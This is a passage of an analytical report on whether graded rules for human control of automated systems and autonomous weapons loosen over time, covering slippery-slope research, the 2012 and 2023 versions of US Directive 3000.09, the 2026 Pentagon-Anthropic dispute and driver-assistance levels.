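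Volokh says that his analysis "cries out for empirical research" but admits that such research is hard to do. He proposes statistical models of when slippage occurs, work by psychologists on the shortcuts he describes, and histories that sort legal changes by whether they resulted from a slippery slope. He also wants studies of cases where a slippery slope seemed plausible but did not occur. A researcher who collects only rules that loosened will find a first step behind each one, but cannot tell how many first steps were followed by no further loosening.

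## Do graded categories slide more easily than a single line?

A government that worries about autonomous weapons can ban every weapon that attacks without a human command. It can also sort weapons into tiers and demand more human control in some than in others. There is a plausible argument that the tiers will loosen faster than the ban. It has four premises:

1. Adjacent tiers differ little, so moving a system by one tier seldom looks serious.
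2. Every extra tier adds a boundary, so more systems end up close to one.
3. Once officials have put a borderline system in the looser tier, they compare the next system with it.
4. People let small steps pass without much scrutiny.

Graded categories may slide more easily than a single line for two reasons. Small changes draw less scrutiny, which Volokh calls small change tolerance, and a scale with ten levels has nine boundaries where a mistake can happen instead of one. But a mistake at one of nine boundaries usually does less harm. If a bank wrongly moves its fraud software from level 7 to level 8 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, analysts have to ask for information that they used to receive automatically. Under a rule with a single line, if the bank wrongly decides that the software falls outside the rule, nobody has to supervise it at all.

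Rizzo and Whitman show how comparing cases can produce a slide. They place cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 the clearest case against it. Officials treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. They take the action in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.9 because it resembles the last, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.1, where the action is plainly wrong. The standard of comparison never changes, but the small differences add up because officials compare each new case only with the previous one.

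The direction of this slide depends on where officials start. If their first cases had clearly called for refusal, the same habit of comparison would have led them to refuse less clear cases too. So comparison can also tighten a tier. If a bank's risk committee decides early on that a 72-hour "temporary hold" counts as a block and needs an analyst's approval, later committees will probably say the same about a 48-hour hold.

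### Experiments on moving boundaries

In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) tested whether people extend categories in this way. They concluded that slippery slope arguments can have an objective basis in how people redraw category boundaries. The more similar the two ends of a slope are, the more likely people are to put them in one category, and the stronger they find the argument.

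*The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) reports an experiment in which 60 psychology students at Cardiff University read a fictional story about Finland. In the story, the government bans building on land with an "unusually high number" of large animal species. Two places with 114 and 149 species had not qualified, and two with 224 and 259 had. Half of the students had to decide whether a place with 179 species should qualify. Of these, 15 first learned that a place with 194 species had qualified, and 11 of them said yes. The other 15 first learned that a place with 218 species had qualified, and none said yes.

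The students may have looked for the nearest precedent. The place with 179 species is 30 away from the nearest failure. A success at 194 is closer, at 15 away, but a success at 218 is farther, at 39 away. This would explain why a precedent near the boundary shifted the boundary and one well inside the category did not.

The remaining 30 students rated how convincing they found a slippery slope argument about the same places. A housing association warned that protecting the place with 194 species (218 in the other version) would lead to protection for the one with 179. The average rating was 4 in the 194 version, where the boundary was more likely to move, and 2.6 in the 218 version.

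*The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, Corner's 2008 doctoral thesis, reports two follow-ups. In one, 40 students judged the place with 179 species twice, first knowing that a place with 218 had qualified, and again after learning that one with 194 had too. Only a minority said it qualified the first time, but half did the second time. The same person can therefore redraw a boundary, even if no successor with different views takes over. Nobody switched from yes to no, which Corner takes to show that students weren't changing their answers just because they were asked again. A control group that answered twice without a new precedent would have tested this better.

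The other follow-up used crimes instead of numbers. An imaginary island punishes some crimes with less than 20 years in prison and all others with 20 years or more. Some of the 52 students read an argument that if assault with a knife went into the lighter category, assault with a gun would follow. They rated it 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. The others read the same argument with unarmed assault in place of assault with a knife, and rated it 2.7. When Corner then told the students that the lesser assault had gone into the lighter category, those who had read about the knife were also more willing to put assault with a gun there (5.2 against 3.8).

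These results support the premise about comparison, but they don't show that tiers slide more than a single line, because both stories have only two categories. In both, the boundary between the categories is vague. Nobody told the students how many species counted as "unusually high". If the rule had required 200, the place with 194 could not have qualified without someone openly breaking or changing the rule. The students also had little to go on except the precedents, whereas an official can usually also consult the rule's purpose.

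### Four small steps or one large one

The number of tiers matters more if reviewers judge each change by its size. Suppose the bank's software proposes 1,000 blocks a month, of which five are wrongful. At level 5, an analyst must approve each block and catches four of the five wrongful ones. At looser levels, the analyst has less chance to catch wrongful blocks.

| Level | Wrongful blocks that stand each month | Added by the latest step | Added since level 5 |
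|---|---|---|---|
| 5: acts only if the analyst approves | 1 | – | – |
| 6: acts unless the analyst objects in time | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7: acts, then informs the analyst | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8: acts, and informs the analyst on request | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 9: acts, and chooses what to report | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The risk committee refuses any change that would add more than one wrongful block a month. When a manager proposes going straight from level 5 to level 9, the committee refuses because the change would add four. The manager then proposes moving up one level a year. Each step adds only one wrongful block a month, so the committee approves all four and the software reaches level 9. If the rule had offered only levels 5 and 9, the committee would never have loosened the rule.

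Now suppose the committee compares every proposal with level 5 instead of with last year's level. It approves level 6, which adds one wrongful block, but refuses level 7, which would add two, however often the manager asks. In general, if reviewers tolerate a change of size *t*, *n* steps can take them as far as *n* × *t* when they measure from the previous step, but no further than *t* when they measure from the original baseline.

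Comparing changes with the original baseline needn't stop the bank from learning. If better software makes only one wrongful proposal a month, then even level 9 lets at most one wrongful block a month stand. That is no worse than level 5 was at the start, so the committee can approve the whole jump to level 9 at once. But the comparison misses objections unrelated to error rates, and it depends on somebody preserving the baseline. If the bank reissues its rule and treats level 6 as the new starting point, the slide can resume.

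A single line may have the same weakness. Suppose the bank had no tiers, only a rule that an analyst must approve every block above £1,000. If managers raised the limit by 10% a year, it would pass £5,000 after 17 years, and a committee that compared each limit only with the previous year's would never see a large change. How easily people can move a rule gradually depends on the size of the smallest amendment they can propose, so a single line set at a sum of money can slide more easily than three tiers.

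### What a middle tier can protect

Tiers can also prevent a slide, because they give people somewhere to stop. Rizzo and Whitman think a stopping rule is more likely to hold if people don't regard it as arbitrary. Their example of a fragile rule is one that allows the execution of murderers with an IQ of 71 or more, but not lower. Somebody will ask why one point should matter, and the limit can then move by the same small steps as the individual decisions it replaced. A £1,000 limit is open to the same question. The boundary between level 5 and level 6 is easier to defend, because it determines what happens when the analyst doesn't respond.

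A middle tier also gives moderates an option they can vote for. Suppose the bank's board has nine members. Three want an analyst to approve every block, three want the software to act under supervision, and three want no analyst at all. If the board can choose only between approval and full automation, the three moderates have to pick a side, and if two of them find the approval queue intolerable, full automation wins by five votes to four. If supervision is also an option, and the members at each extreme prefer it to the opposite extreme, it beats either one by six votes to three, so in this case the tiered rule leads to less automation than the single line.

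Some systems are hard to place on either side of a single line. The American Patriot and Phalanx systems and Israel's Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles. A crew switches them on and can override them, but doesn't have to approve each shot. Governments would have to argue about whether a ban on "autonomous weapons" covers these systems. A rule with tiers would class them as having a human on the loop, so governments could argue about something more useful, such as how many seconds the crew needs to override a shot.

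### Weapons that change by increments

*Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 essay by the American law professors Anderson and Waxman, argues that this kind of difficulty would defeat a ban altogether. Its example is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town. At first the robot only looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. The next version attacks unless the operator vetoes it. A later one asks permission to fire only if it predicts civilian harm above a set level. Because an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator, designers may eventually cut the link and let the robot act alone.

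Each version has a sensible military reason behind it, and Anderson and Waxman doubt that anyone could identify a clear break between human and machine control. They therefore expect governments to disagree about what a ban covers. They also think the states most likely to build such weapons would ignore a ban, and that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if machines eventually aim more accurately than soldiers. Instead, they want governments to review each weapon under the existing laws of war during its development, and to build shared standards gradually. In a later commentary, Anderson describes a treaty as an attempt to pre-empt the "still unclear, end-state of this slow technological creep".

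Supporters of a ban had answers to part of this. The campaign against "killer robots", quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, wanted to prohibit weapons that could "select and attack targets without any human intervention". That test depends on what the human does, so it can apply to any version of the scouting robot. Human Rights Watch had already extended its own definition to weapons whose human supervision was only nominal. It wanted to ban development as well as use, which Anderson and Waxman thought went much too far. But if the change will be too gradual to notice, as they argue, that is a reason to stop it early.

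Gradual change doesn't make it impossible to draw a line, either. Anderson and Waxman themselves mention the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain munitions weighing less than 400 grams, although a projectile of 399 grams is hardly different from one of 401. But human control can't be measured as weight can. Deciding whether supervision is "too limited" takes judgment, so disputes over borderline weapons would continue under a ban, as Anderson and Waxman predict, though the first version of their robot would still be clearly legal and the last clearly illegal.

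Their alternative has its own weakness, because reviewers who look at one subsystem at a time are in the same position as the committee that compares each proposal with the last. Anderson and Waxman do set a fixed baseline by requiring every weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. This baseline limits harm but doesn't require a person to take part. They accept this because they think a weapon should be judged morally by how well it performs, whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Such reviews would offer little protection to someone who wants to keep humans in the loop for other reasons.

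Anderson and Waxman also predict that people who come to trust self-driving cars will expect similar technology in weapons. They would see this as a reasonable response to experience, but a supporter of the ban could cite the same prediction as an example of a slippery slope.

### Is supervision the unstable tier?

Anderson and Waxman warn that a person nominally on the loop may have too little time or independent information to overrule the machine. If so, the middle tier may be the least stable of the three, because people do badly at the supervision it requires.

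In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of why people struggle to monitor automation. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over if it fails. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she says that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

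Taking over is hard too. Operators lose skills they don't use, so a formerly expert operator may be clumsy by the time the automation fails, and it is likely to fail when the process needs unusual handling. An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to intervene within seconds can't do that. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to judge those decisions is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

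Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Otherwise, she says, operators need alarms, regular simulator practice or a short period of manual control in each shift. These remedies get harder to justify as the automation improves. She points out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. But a manager who sees that nobody has intervened for a year will be tempted to cut the training budget, which would leave operators unable to supervise the system.

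Her argument applies best where failures are rare and sudden. An analyst who handles 40 fraud alerts a day has regular decisions to make, and can lift a mistaken block an hour later. The analyst may still suffer from automation bias, but the half-hour limit has little bearing on the job. Supervision is therefore less stable in some jobs than in others, and a rule-maker should ask how often the person has to act and how quickly.

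### Google's abandoned highway system

Google's self-driving car unit, now called Waymo, tried to build a product for the middle tier. Crider (2020) reports that John Krafcik, then its chief executive, described a system called "Autopilot" that would drive on motorways while the driver supervised with hands off the wheel. The company recruited dozens of employees with long motorway commutes to try it, on condition that they paid attention at all times.

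*Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017, Reuters) reports that some test users napped, put on makeup or fiddled with their phones at up to 56 mph. The company stopped developing features that needed a driver to take over in dangerous situations. Google had seen its highway driving system as a quick way to get a product to market, but a couple of days after the napping incident it decided to work only on cars that needed no human intervention (CleanTechnica, 2017). Krafcik said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

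This looks like a multi-peaked preference. Google wanted full automation most. Until that was possible, it preferred to leave people driving their own cars rather than sell them a supervised system, which was closer to its goal but which it considered dangerous. Volokh's savers have the same pattern of preferences, though they reject the middle option because it wastes money.

The evidence has limits. Krafcik told the story in 2017, about five years after the company had envisioned the system, and he didn't join until 2015. By 2017 Waymo had a commercial reason to call supervised driving unsafe, since Tesla was selling it. Safety may not have been the only motive, because CleanTechnica also mentions liability. A company that avoids the middle tier for fear of lawsuits might return to it if the law put more of the blame on drivers.

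Google's decision also shows that an unstable middle tier doesn't have to lead to a slide toward less human control. The company never sold the supervised system, so customers had no chance to get used to it and ask for more automation. Some people leave the middle tier by taking back control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

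A slide is more likely where the middle tier is already in place. If the bank finds that its analysts almost never object to automatic blocks, it could go back to requiring their approval or stop supervising the blocks. Either change would solve the problem of inattentive supervisors, but only ending supervision would save money.

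## Have US rules on autonomous weapons loosened with each revision?

US rules on autonomous weapons have had only one substantive revision that outsiders can check, and it loosened some requirements while tightening others. The Department of Defense has sorted weapons by degree of human control since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). A 2017 amendment only updated job titles and references. The substantive revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the first version in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further update, but no new text was public by early December.

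### What the directive requires

The directive categorises weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, like a homing missile fired at a particular aircraft. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by the early 1990s, arguably fits this definition, according to Just Security. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it.

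Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to a human in the loop, and supervised ones to a human on the loop. But the directive treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, so a weapon can count as "autonomous" even when a person watches every shot.

A weapon's category helps determine how much scrutiny it gets inside the Pentagon. Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three top officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive ones skip this senior review and go through the ordinary approval process.

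Neither version of the directive requires a human in the loop or uses that phrase, although many people believe the directive does require one. Both versions say that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet this standard by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets. The senior review exists because the Pentagon might want to approve such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

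The directive doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. That is reasonable, since a crew under missile attack can't deliberate for as long as someone planning a strike for next week. But the vagueness also means officials could gradually accept less human judgment without amending the directive.

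### What changed in 2023

The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they defended a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks that were very fast or came in large numbers. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. For example, a gun on an uncrewed navy patrol boat might pick out and shoot approaching drones while an operator on land watches and can stop it. This gun would have needed senior approval twice under the 2012 version but needs none under the 2023 version.

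The new exemption also has fewer conditions than the old one. A supervised weapon that protects a crewed ship is exempt only for "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The clause on uncrewed vessels contains neither condition, and the directive's flow chart also leaves out the time condition, so the omission is probably deliberate. As written, the exemption could cover a gun that fires at a slow boat even if an operator would have had ten minutes to assess it. The operator must still be able to stop the gun, and the target must be "materiel", meaning equipment. The 2012 version instead prohibited "selecting humans as targets". Neither wording clearly protects the crew of an attacking boat.

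The 2012 conditions suggest that the exemption exists because people may die if a weapon has to wait for approval of each shot. That reason doesn't apply to an empty boat facing a slow attacker, so the 2023 exemption needs a broader one, perhaps that supervised defence against equipment carries little risk. But the broader reason would also cover a weapon defending an unstaffed radar station, which still needs a senior review because the exemption for bases applies only to those with personnel. Anyone who wanted to widen the exemption again could point out that inconsistency.

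| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same | Unchanged |
| Supervised defence of crewed ships and bases | Exempt if the weapon is aboard the ship or defends a fixed base | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network | Looser |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt | Looser |
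| Armed drone that loses its radio link | Must not attack targets that no operator has selected | No specific rule | Looser |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such limit | Slightly looser |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A particular formation counts, but a type of tank does not | Tighter |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit duty to repeat the senior review | New review if the change is substantial | Tighter |
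| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area | Tighter |
| Claiming an exemption | No written record required | Guidance must require a written record | Tighter |

The deleted 2012 rule covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that lost their radio link, which an enemy can jam. It allowed an American drone to finish attacking a target that an operator had chosen, but not to choose another. According to Just Security, when Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight and prioritise targets after losing the signal.

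The deletion has a limited effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no such mode. The deletion matters for drones that do this unintentionally. The 2012 version required a design that prevented it, while the 2023 version relies on general requirements for testing and reliability.

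On paper, the waiver has also become easier to use. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case. Any one of four officials can now request the waiver, whereas the 2012 version named three officials together. The waiver may now cover the senior review's legal check, but a separate clause still requires the armed services to check the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has replaced the chairman in the senior review.

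The most useful tightening applies to modified weapons. A weapon needs a new review if a change to its software, mission, targets or operating environment takes it outside what senior officials approved. Officials must therefore compare the current weapon with the one that passed review, however many small updates came in between. The rule doesn't help with exempt weapons, which have no senior approval to compare against.

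### When the target group scatters

The new definition of a "specific target group" affects the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. An operator can select a group instead of each individual target, so a looser definition of a group lets the machine make more of the choices.

Just Security describes a case that tests this boundary. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks presumed to be from the formation.

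The 2023 definitions settle some versions of this case. Suppose the formation had 12 tanks and the drones, or an aircraft feeding them data, tracked every tank as the formation scattered. The drones would still be attacking the individual targets the operator selected, so they would remain semi-autonomous.

If nobody tracked the tanks and the drones attack anything nearby that looks like the right model, the drones are selecting their own targets, because the directive says explicitly that "a particular model of tank" is not a specific target group. A weapon designed to do this needs a senior review. The definition rules out broad classes of target, although Just Security says that the directive's examples merely suggest such classes are too vague. The 2012 version had no definition, so a commander could more easily have argued that "the tanks in that valley" were a group.

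In the difficult version, which lies between these two, the drones lose track of the tanks but search only the area the tanks could have reached. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the search area is a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If four tanks of the same model from another unit are also in the circle, and the drones attack whichever matching tanks they find first, on average one target in four is a tank no operator selected. If both sides use that model, some of those four other tanks might belong to an ally.

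The directive counts a missile that locks on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if the forces using it "maximize the probability" that its sensor will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. But it sets no minimum for that probability. A commander might do everything possible to raise it and still reach only 75%.

Another clause requires a weapon to stop or request more operator input if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If the commander meant to hit a formation at one location, the drones should request input before searching a circle 20 km across. If jamming prevents the request, they should stop. But a commander who anticipates this can set a larger area before launch. The old rule on lost links would have been more restrictive, because it limited the drones to targets an operator had already selected.

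The boundary could therefore move without any amendment. Officials might first accept that a formation spread over 1 km is still the same formation, then accept 3 km because it resembles the earlier case, and eventually treat every tank in the search area as part of the group. Just Security calls for the Pentagon to clarify the definition for such cases. A maximum search area, or a minimum probability that each target is one of those selected, would make this drift easier to notice.

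### How officials and critics read the 2023 version

Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change". He told Breaking Defense that its aims included clarifying the language and adding the Pentagon's newer AI principles, one of which requires the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own report on the update, quotes an official who expected AI to play "an increasing role in a range of systems".

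Horowitz was right that the central standard and the two-stage review survived. His statement that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements" was about a new working group that prepares the paperwork for senior officials. The statement would be wrong if applied to which weapons need approval, because of the exemption for the defence of uncrewed vehicles.

Human Rights Watch reviewed the new version with Harvard Law School's clinic and agreed that it did not radically change the policy. But the review criticised several edits, including the removal of the word "control" from several passages. The United States had repeatedly objected to that word in international talks on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official said the department had removed it for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how "control" differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because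 it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to do so.

This criticism is weaker than it appears. The review's main example is a phrase about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties", such as hackers, which has little to do with whether an operator approves an attack. The word "control" also remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, where it matters more. The 2012 definition required "human control" over the decision to select targets, and the 2023 definition requires "operator control" over it. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the requirement is the same.

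Human Rights Watch also objected to a change in what testing has to achieve. In the 2012 version, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and were robust enough to minimise certain failures. In the 2023 version, they provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee that a weapon will never fail, but it sets a lower standard and leaves the Pentagon to decide what is sufficient.

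The new definition of an "unintended engagement" still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so Human Rights Watch's fear that it covers only attacks on the wrong target seems exaggerated.

The complaint about secrecy is more serious. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or perhaps officials had classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous or exempt. When a reporter asked again after the update, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The new written records of exemptions could help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders would need to see them, or at least a count of weapons in each category.

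### The dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, some suppliers set limits on how the Pentagon could use AI in weapons, beyond those in the directive. On 9 January 2026, an order called for a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic in February and March for refusing contract changes that would have removed the safeguards.

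Anthropic's limit was stricter than the Pentagon's own directive. The directive allows fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them, whereas Anthropic ruled out the use of its models in such weapons altogether. Allowing "any lawful use" removes that additional limit. It also makes the directive a more important safeguard, although the directive is an internal policy that the department's leaders can rewrite.

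Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The decision alone does not establish that, because a government can think that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide what its weapons do and still keep strict rules of its own. The decision would be stronger evidence of a slide if the Pentagon then loosened its own rules.

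In June the White House turned the Pentagon's position towards suppliers into general policy. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that no company may have the ability to prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or to disable or secretly modify it. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but a supplier that builds a technical block on certain uses into its model would probably violate it.

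One argument for this, unrelated to autonomous weapons, is that soldiers could be in danger if a company switched off their software during a battle. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the US National Security Agency, makes a related point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. He thinks the memorandum is meant to manage the government's dependence on AI that it can't build itself, and he doesn't regard it as deregulation.

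### An update with no public text

The memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, also gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deadline for the update was 3 September. Three months later, the 2023 version was still the latest public one. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it, or missed the deadline.

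In the memorandum, the White House tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". A senior review that takes place twice is an obvious candidate for shortening. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would meet this definition, and someone who reads a log the next morning might too, depending on how quickly the correction is needed. The memorandum neither repeats nor repeals the directive's phrase about human judgment.

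US senator Ruben Gallego questioned in a letter whether 90 days was enough time to study the risks to American troops (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly-fire incidents. He also warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American access to their bases or airspace, and that this would give an adversary a reason to provoke one by manipulating a hastily introduced system.

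Yearly reviews could matter more than the first update. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive is now on a fixed revision cycle linked to changing technology. The Pentagon already had to update or cancel its directives within ten years, but a yearly review gives officials ten chances to make small changes in that time. They can use these reviews to correct mistakes as well as to loosen rules. Small changes are less likely to add up if reviewers compare each one with the 2023 version.

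Other decisions are increasing the pressure to move quickly. On 5 November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). An official who hesitates therefore creates a record that superiors can see. The guidance still requires legal reviews, but it makes caution riskier for the people who carry them out.

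The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. It should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). As the armed forces buy more uncrewed vehicles, more of the weapons that protect those vehicles will fall under the 2023 exemption. This would be migration, because a growing share of autonomous weapons would avoid senior review. The command will also have influence and a stake in how the directive treats drones.

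### Targeting software and Congress

The directive applies to weapons, but software now makes some of the choices that precede their launch. A program might combine satellite images and intercepted messages, rank 200 possible targets and recommend a weapon for each. If an officer approves the list and a pilot drops the bombs, every weapon involved is semi-autonomous or simpler. Yet the software may have influenced who gets attacked more than the officer did, especially if the officer had little time for each target. Unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 version explicitly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

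CSIS proposes to treat the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring targeting software within the definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS also wants the military to integrate such systems into its doctrine, tactics and training, so it is proposing wider use as well as regulation. A broader definition would need categories that fit software, because a program that only sorts images presumably shouldn't need the same review as one that chooses whom to attack.

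The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly make the Pentagon extend its rules to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change" and that the Pentagon had used a lot of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Planning normally involves many specialists who check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its recommendation.

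The Pentagon has reportedly revised its targeting doctrine. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state news agency, says that humans initiate action under the current rules, but that the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI does so under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed several years of study. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) names Bloomberg as the original source. These are second-hand accounts in translation, so the doctrine's exact wording is uncertain. If they are accurate, the doctrine anticipates a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop but does not yet authorise it.

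A Senate committee has approved a draft that would write the review process and the duty of human judgment into law. In the summer of 2026, the House and Senate provisions were both committee drafts that still needed the approval of both chambers. The Senate draft would make the rules harder to loosen, because a new defence secretary could no longer drop the senior review by signing a new directive. But if Congress copied the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, officials would still decide what it means.

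Making the rules harder to change also has a drawback. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves.

### The five questions

The written rules have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. The 2023 version exempts more supervised defensive weapons from senior review, but it also defines target groups more strictly and requires new reviews for modified weapons. We can't tell whether practice has changed, because the Pentagon doesn't publish how many weapons it puts in each category or how often it grants waivers.

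There is little sign that the 2012 version's drafters would have refused the 2023 version. They excluded uncrewed vehicles from the exemption, which meant that senior officials had to approve the weapons defending those vehicles, but did not ban them. The drafters might well have refused to let offensive autonomous weapons go ahead without any senior approval, but the 2023 version also requires that approval unless it is waived, and the 2012 version permitted waivers too.

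The first exemption may plausibly have led to the second. Once a supervised gun could defend a crewed ship without senior review, requiring that review for the same gun on an uncrewed ship may have seemed inconsistent. This resembles Volokh's equality slope. But the growing number of uncrewed vehicles could have led to the 2023 exemption even without the earlier one, and officials' public explanations of the update don't settle the question. How one step led to the next is clearer for 2026, though the last step may not have happened yet. The order on "any lawful use" led to the dispute with Anthropic, and the memorandum that followed both restricted suppliers and reopened the directive.

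Little public evidence supports the new exemption. Horowitz cited clarity, advances in AI and ten years of change, but none of these shows how often a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat fires at the wrong target. The Pentagon may have such data from tests or from similar weapons on crewed ships. It can't have learned much from the senior reviews if no weapon had needed one by 2019.

The 2023 revision was the first to remove a requirement, so no revision has yet had the chance to restore one. The next could do so, for example by bringing back the rule on lost radio links or by limiting the exemption for uncrewed vessels to attacks that leave no time for approval. Revisions can also add requirements, as the tighter rules on target groups and modified weapons show.

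## Have road rules kept driver assistance apart from self-driving?

The legal distinction between driver assistance and self-driving has not changed since UN delegates wrote it into a vehicle regulation, but assisted cars now come much closer to driving themselves. Someone using driver assistance is still the driver and is responsible for what the car does. But since 2024, delegates have agreed that this driver may take both hands off the wheel and that the car may overtake without the driver's approval. Separate rules that let cars drive with nobody at the wheel have reduced human control much further, though regulators have also pulled back after incidents on the road.

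### Where the line runs

SAE International's scale has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Supervises constantly and corrects mistakes |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
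| 4 | Drives within limits, such as one city | Need not take over within those limits |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Need not take over |

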